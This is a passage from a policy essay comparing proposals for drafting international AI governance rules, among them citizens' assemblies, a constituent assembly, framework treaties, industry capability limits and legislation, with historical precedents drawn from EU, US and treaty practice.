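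Suppose two rivals each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other side will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds, so each side mainly needs a reason to trust the other.

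Landemore and Tang call for verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and judge models against the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang instead propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

A witness can raise *p* but can't change what the outcomes are worth to the players. If a lone lead were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be each side's better choice whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government may see the race that way if it thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others. A government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated also has little reason to slow down, however much it trusts its rival.

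A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had explained how the public could write a text. The work would have three tiers:

- AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce an interim statement, within months, of what people want from AI and what it should never do;
- people would discuss and correct this statement with one another online, with AI facilitators;
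- local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The UN would convene the last assembly. Its text would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain weight over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Governments could ignore the text but not rewrite it. If time ran out, the text from the latest completed tier would stand.

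The first tier is the weak point because the companies would own the systems that summarise the answers. Landemore concedes this and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values of AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Later tiers could correct a skewed summary, but they would start from it. The European Convention's members had the same difficulty with the praesidium's drafts.

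*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) gives citizens a narrower task. A council of a hundred randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a company trains its models to follow. The candidates would come from AI companies, research organisations and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that involve its models. The council could not write its own constitution, but competition among the drafters would make it harder for any one of them to exploit that limit than it was for the Oregon school districts, whose voters saw a single budget. The government's AI standards centre, CAISI, would help train the members and vet the candidates, so it could influence the choice without having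 a vote.

Governments have convened national citizens' assemblies, with mixed results. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017. A parliamentary committee dropped some of the grounds they had proposed, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in May 2018. In France, Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter". He immediately rejected three of their 149 proposals, and the government weakened many others. In 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Irish voters had the final say on the main question, whereas Macron's promise was only political.

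### A constituent assembly

Rufo Guerreschi's Harnessing AI Risk Initiative is modelled on the convention that wrote the US constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. In the version Guerreschi published in 2024, seven or more diverse countries would agree on a mandate and election rules for an assembly. The assembly would then draft a treaty for an organisation that would set safety standards, ban dangerous AI and run a public laboratory costing at least $15 billion.

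Voters in the participating countries would elect 20% of the delegates directly, and a random draw would pick another 5%. The assembly would weight votes by population and economic output, and the weight for output would fall to zero as literacy and internet access spread. The United States and China could join at any time, but neither's membership would take effect until both had joined.

In 1787, the Articles of Confederation could be changed only if every state legislature agreed. The Constitutional Convention was instructed to revise the Articles, but the delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had ratified it, so a state that refused could no longer stop the others. Congress sent the draft to the states without amending it. Each state's ratifying convention could recommend changes but had to accept or reject the text as it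 stood. North Carolina and Rhode Island did not ratify until November 1789 and May 1790, when the new government was already working.

Guerreschi's design would remove the veto in the same way, and the treaty would apply only to countries that ratified it. But the countries most likely to stay out of an AI assembly are the two with the most advanced AI, whereas Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates to Philadelphia, was small and surrounded by states that could threaten its trade. In spring 2024 the initiative reported meetings with the UN missions of four African and South American countries.

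### A framework treaty with protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), written by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes that governments agree on institutions and general duties first and add detailed protocols later. Villalobos and Maas assess the strengths and limits of this approach in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024).

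Governments would write both a framework treaty and its protocols, and each country would ratify them separately. If talks on a protocol failed, the framework would still provide regular meetings and a secretariat, but it would set no specific limits.

The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Climate negotiators took the same approach but needed far longer. They adopted a framework in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took effect only in 2005, without the United States. Affordable substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals were expected soon, but frontier models have no such substitute.

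The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a framework convention, so its members could add a protocol on testing frontier models once the treaty is in force.

### An agreement among laboratories, or a law

In June 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 leaders that AI safety should not be left to companies and asked for an international forum to set testing standards (Broadband Breakfast, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, 2026). The same month, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*.

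By November their proposal relied on companies. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would start (Rosario (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods improve, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

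Their main measure would be *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower scores. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

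Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. The companies that wrote the rules could also change them, and if they failed to agree, each would keep its own framework. Companies have mostly weakened their frameworks when they revised them. A shared text would be harder for one company to edit quietly, though several under the same commercial pressure might agree to weaken it.

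The companies have already promised President Trump that they will develop common standards. Six of them signed a White House accord on 29 September that relies on self-regulation and that Trump called "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Anthropic wants legislation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued hours before OpenAI's essay appeared that self-regulation is not enough. Under his proposal, public agencies or licensed evaluators would test models and could block their training or release. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan was more critical in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's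 own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

| Proposal | Who drafts | Who can rewrite the text | If talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | Undecided | Governments | National laws and company frameworks |
| Landemore's three tiers | AI models, then citizens | Citizens in each later tier | The latest text stands, without legal force |
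| Frazier's council | Companies, researchers and petitioners | Later councils | Not specified |
| Guerreschi's assembly | Delegates, by weighted majority | The assembly; countries then ratify or refuse | No treaty for those that refuse |
| Framework treaty | Governments | Governments, one protocol at a time | The framework, without specific limits |
| OpenAI's shared limits | AI companies | The same companies | Each company's own framework |
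| Amodei's law | Legislators | Legislators | Existing law |

### Devices that protect a draft

Under a *written reasons* requirement, whoever changes a text must defend the change in writing. The EU uses one for technical rules drafted by its banking authority, the EBA. The European Commission adopts the rules but may not change their content without first coordinating with the EBA. In 2017 the Commission proposed four changes to the EBA's draft on online payment security, and the EBA publicly disagreed with three. The most disputed change would have required banks to keep a backup channel for payment apps. The Commission kept this requirement but let national regulators exempt banks after consulting the EBA, a compromise the EBA might not otherwise have won.

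The device works less well when the reasons stay among insiders, as they did at the Council of Europe's talks.

*Drafters at the negotiation* can explain why a clause matters and warn the public if governments remove it. Two members of the European Parliament who had sat on the Convention's praesidium, Klaus Hänsch and Íñigo Méndez de Vigo, represented the Parliament at the conference of 2003 and 2004. They had no vote, and governments still restored their vetoes on tax and the long-term budget. Drafters had more influence in the American state conventions of 1788, where James Madison helped win Virginia by 89 to 79 and Alexander Hamilton helped win New York by 30 to 27. Those conventions could only accept or reject the text, so Madison and Hamilton each had to win only one ballot.

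*A deadline after which the draft applies* makes the draft the default. The US Congress used one for military base closures, which almost every member wanted to happen outside their own district. An independent commission wrote a list of bases to close, and the list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. Congress used this method in five rounds between 1988 and 2005 and never blocked a list.

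Parliamentary consent protects a draft only if members are willing to reject a weaker version. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected, by 378 votes to 196, an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank transfer data. Negotiators added safeguards, including checks on American requests by the EU's police agency, and the Parliament approved the new version that July. The rejection worked partly because the Americans wanted the data quickly. A government that is content to have no AI standard has less reason to return with a stricter one.

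*Technical annexes* let governments update details without a new treaty. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, amendments needed the express acceptance of two thirds of the members, and none adopted by the early 1970s took effect. Under the 1974 treaty, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and the rules applied from July 2004. Similarly, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for every member of the Montreal Protocol.

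A frontier AI treaty could set out the duty to test and leave test methods and thresholds to an annex. Governments would still have to decide who writes the annex. If most of the drafters came from AI companies, they could use a fast procedure for changing the annex to loosen the rules as well as tighten them.

### Whether a drafting body is too slow

The three European texts took very different lengths of time.

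| Stage | EU constitution | EU code of practice | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | December 2001 | August 2024 | September 2019 |
| Drafters finished | July 2003 | July 2025 | December 2021 |
| Governments finished | June 2004 | August 2025 | May 2024 |
| In force | December 2009, as the Lisbon Treaty | Duties from August 2025, enforceable for new models from August 2026 | April 2027 at the earliest |
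| Mandate to force | 8 years | 1 year, or 2 until enforcement | At least 7 years and 7 months |

(The code's mandate dates from the AI Act's entry into force. The date for the treaty assumes that enough countries ratify it in December 2026.)

By 30 November 2026, ChatGPT had been available for four years, half as long as the constitution's process took. Governments started work on the Council of Europe's treaty three years before ChatGPT's release. Pachocki expects that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, which may be before the treaty takes effect.

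Even the code, the fastest of the three, has become dated. Its drafters removed automated AI research from the list of mandatory risks, but sixteen months after the final text appeared, Amodei cited the same danger as the reason for a compulsory waiting period.

But drafting took a fairly small part of the long timetables. The European Convention used 19 months of the constitution's eight years, while ratification and its failures took five and a half. The code was faster because a law already required companies to test their models, so the drafters only had to explain how. National legislators could copy this by passing a law with brief duties and a starting date and letting a drafting body fill in the details, but an international body has no such law to build on.

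Landemore proposes publishing an interim text early and letting slower procedures replace it. An assembly could also meet before an emergency. According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, it could set the limits within which officials may act quickly in a crisis, and review afterwards whether they kept to them. This suits questions such as when a government may order a model shut down, but it would be less useful against a danger that nobody had foreseen.

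A deadline alone does little to make governments agree. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours by the end of 2026, but with weeks left they have not done so.

### Whether there are enough experts

Many governments could not staff a drafting body or judge what it produced. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write from Southeast Asia that governments without expertise may in effect outsource their laws to foreign consultants or companies. They propose adding a permanent group on catastrophic risk to the UN's annual dialogue, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund to pay for participation, like the one for the UN's climate panel.

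The number of applicants for the UN's scientific panel showed that experts are available, but those who are both independent and able to access the models are scarcer. Evaluators usually work under contract to the companies whose models they test, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, considers a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in September Governor Newsom signed two of her bills, one creating standards for independent evaluation organisations and the other creating a register of evaluators.

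A body could also divide the work, with citizens or legislators deciding how much risk the public should accept and technical staff turning that decision into tests. Frazier's plan relies on such a division. Someone would need to check that the tests matched the decision.

### Leverage over absent powers

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). After September's calls to slow down, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and China's foreign ministry criticised fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Amodei himself argued that democratic countries can't slow down by more than America's lead over China.

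Companies have reason to follow the rules of markets they want to sell in, and most leading American developers signed the EU code although their government opposed it. The United States also has leverage. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took the models offline, according to Broadband Breakfast. Countries that depend on American models have to consider this leverage before setting conditions on those models.

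Landemore expects reluctant governments to join because outsiders would lose access to joint safety research and to preferential deals on computing power or chips. This might persuade middle-sized countries but is unlikely to persuade the United States, which already has most of the computing power. The Montreal Protocol's members used exclusion successfully by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, but the United States and most other big producers were members.

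The Netherlands, which signed the leaders' statement, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already restricts exports of these machines to China, but it would threaten American supplies only over a much more serious dispute.

An absent government may also change its mind. American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections could bring new legislation in Congress, though Trump opposes broad restrictions. A draft that other countries had already tested would then be useful, much as the Convention's text was to the German government in 2007. Loosening a text in advance to attract an absent government is less likely to work. The Council of Europe's negotiators did this for the United States, which signed the treaty but has not ratified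 it.

### Safeguards that put governments off

The rules that best protect drafters also give governments the most reason not to appoint them. After 2005 the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round of base closures, and Congress refused each time, partly because members knew they would be unable to stop the resulting list of closures. In the World Trade Organization, where rulings also stand by default, the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges. Since December 2019, a country that loses a case has been able to stall the ruling by appealing to a body that has too few judges to hear the case. EU governments have never called a convention under Article 48.

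These cases support modest safeguards over none. Governments could be required to give written reasons for changing a draft, or drafters could be given seats at the negotiation. Governments agreed to the conventions of 1999 and 2001 because they kept the final decision, and they would still keep it under either safeguard. A government that refused even to explain its changes would have to defend its refusal in public.

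Stronger procedures can apply to a narrow set of rules at first. In the treaty on safety at sea, governments accepted automatic adoption for technical rules but kept a way to block amendments, and they still required express consent for changes to the main articles. Governments might accept automatic adoption for methods of testing a frontier model well before they accept it for the decision to stop one.
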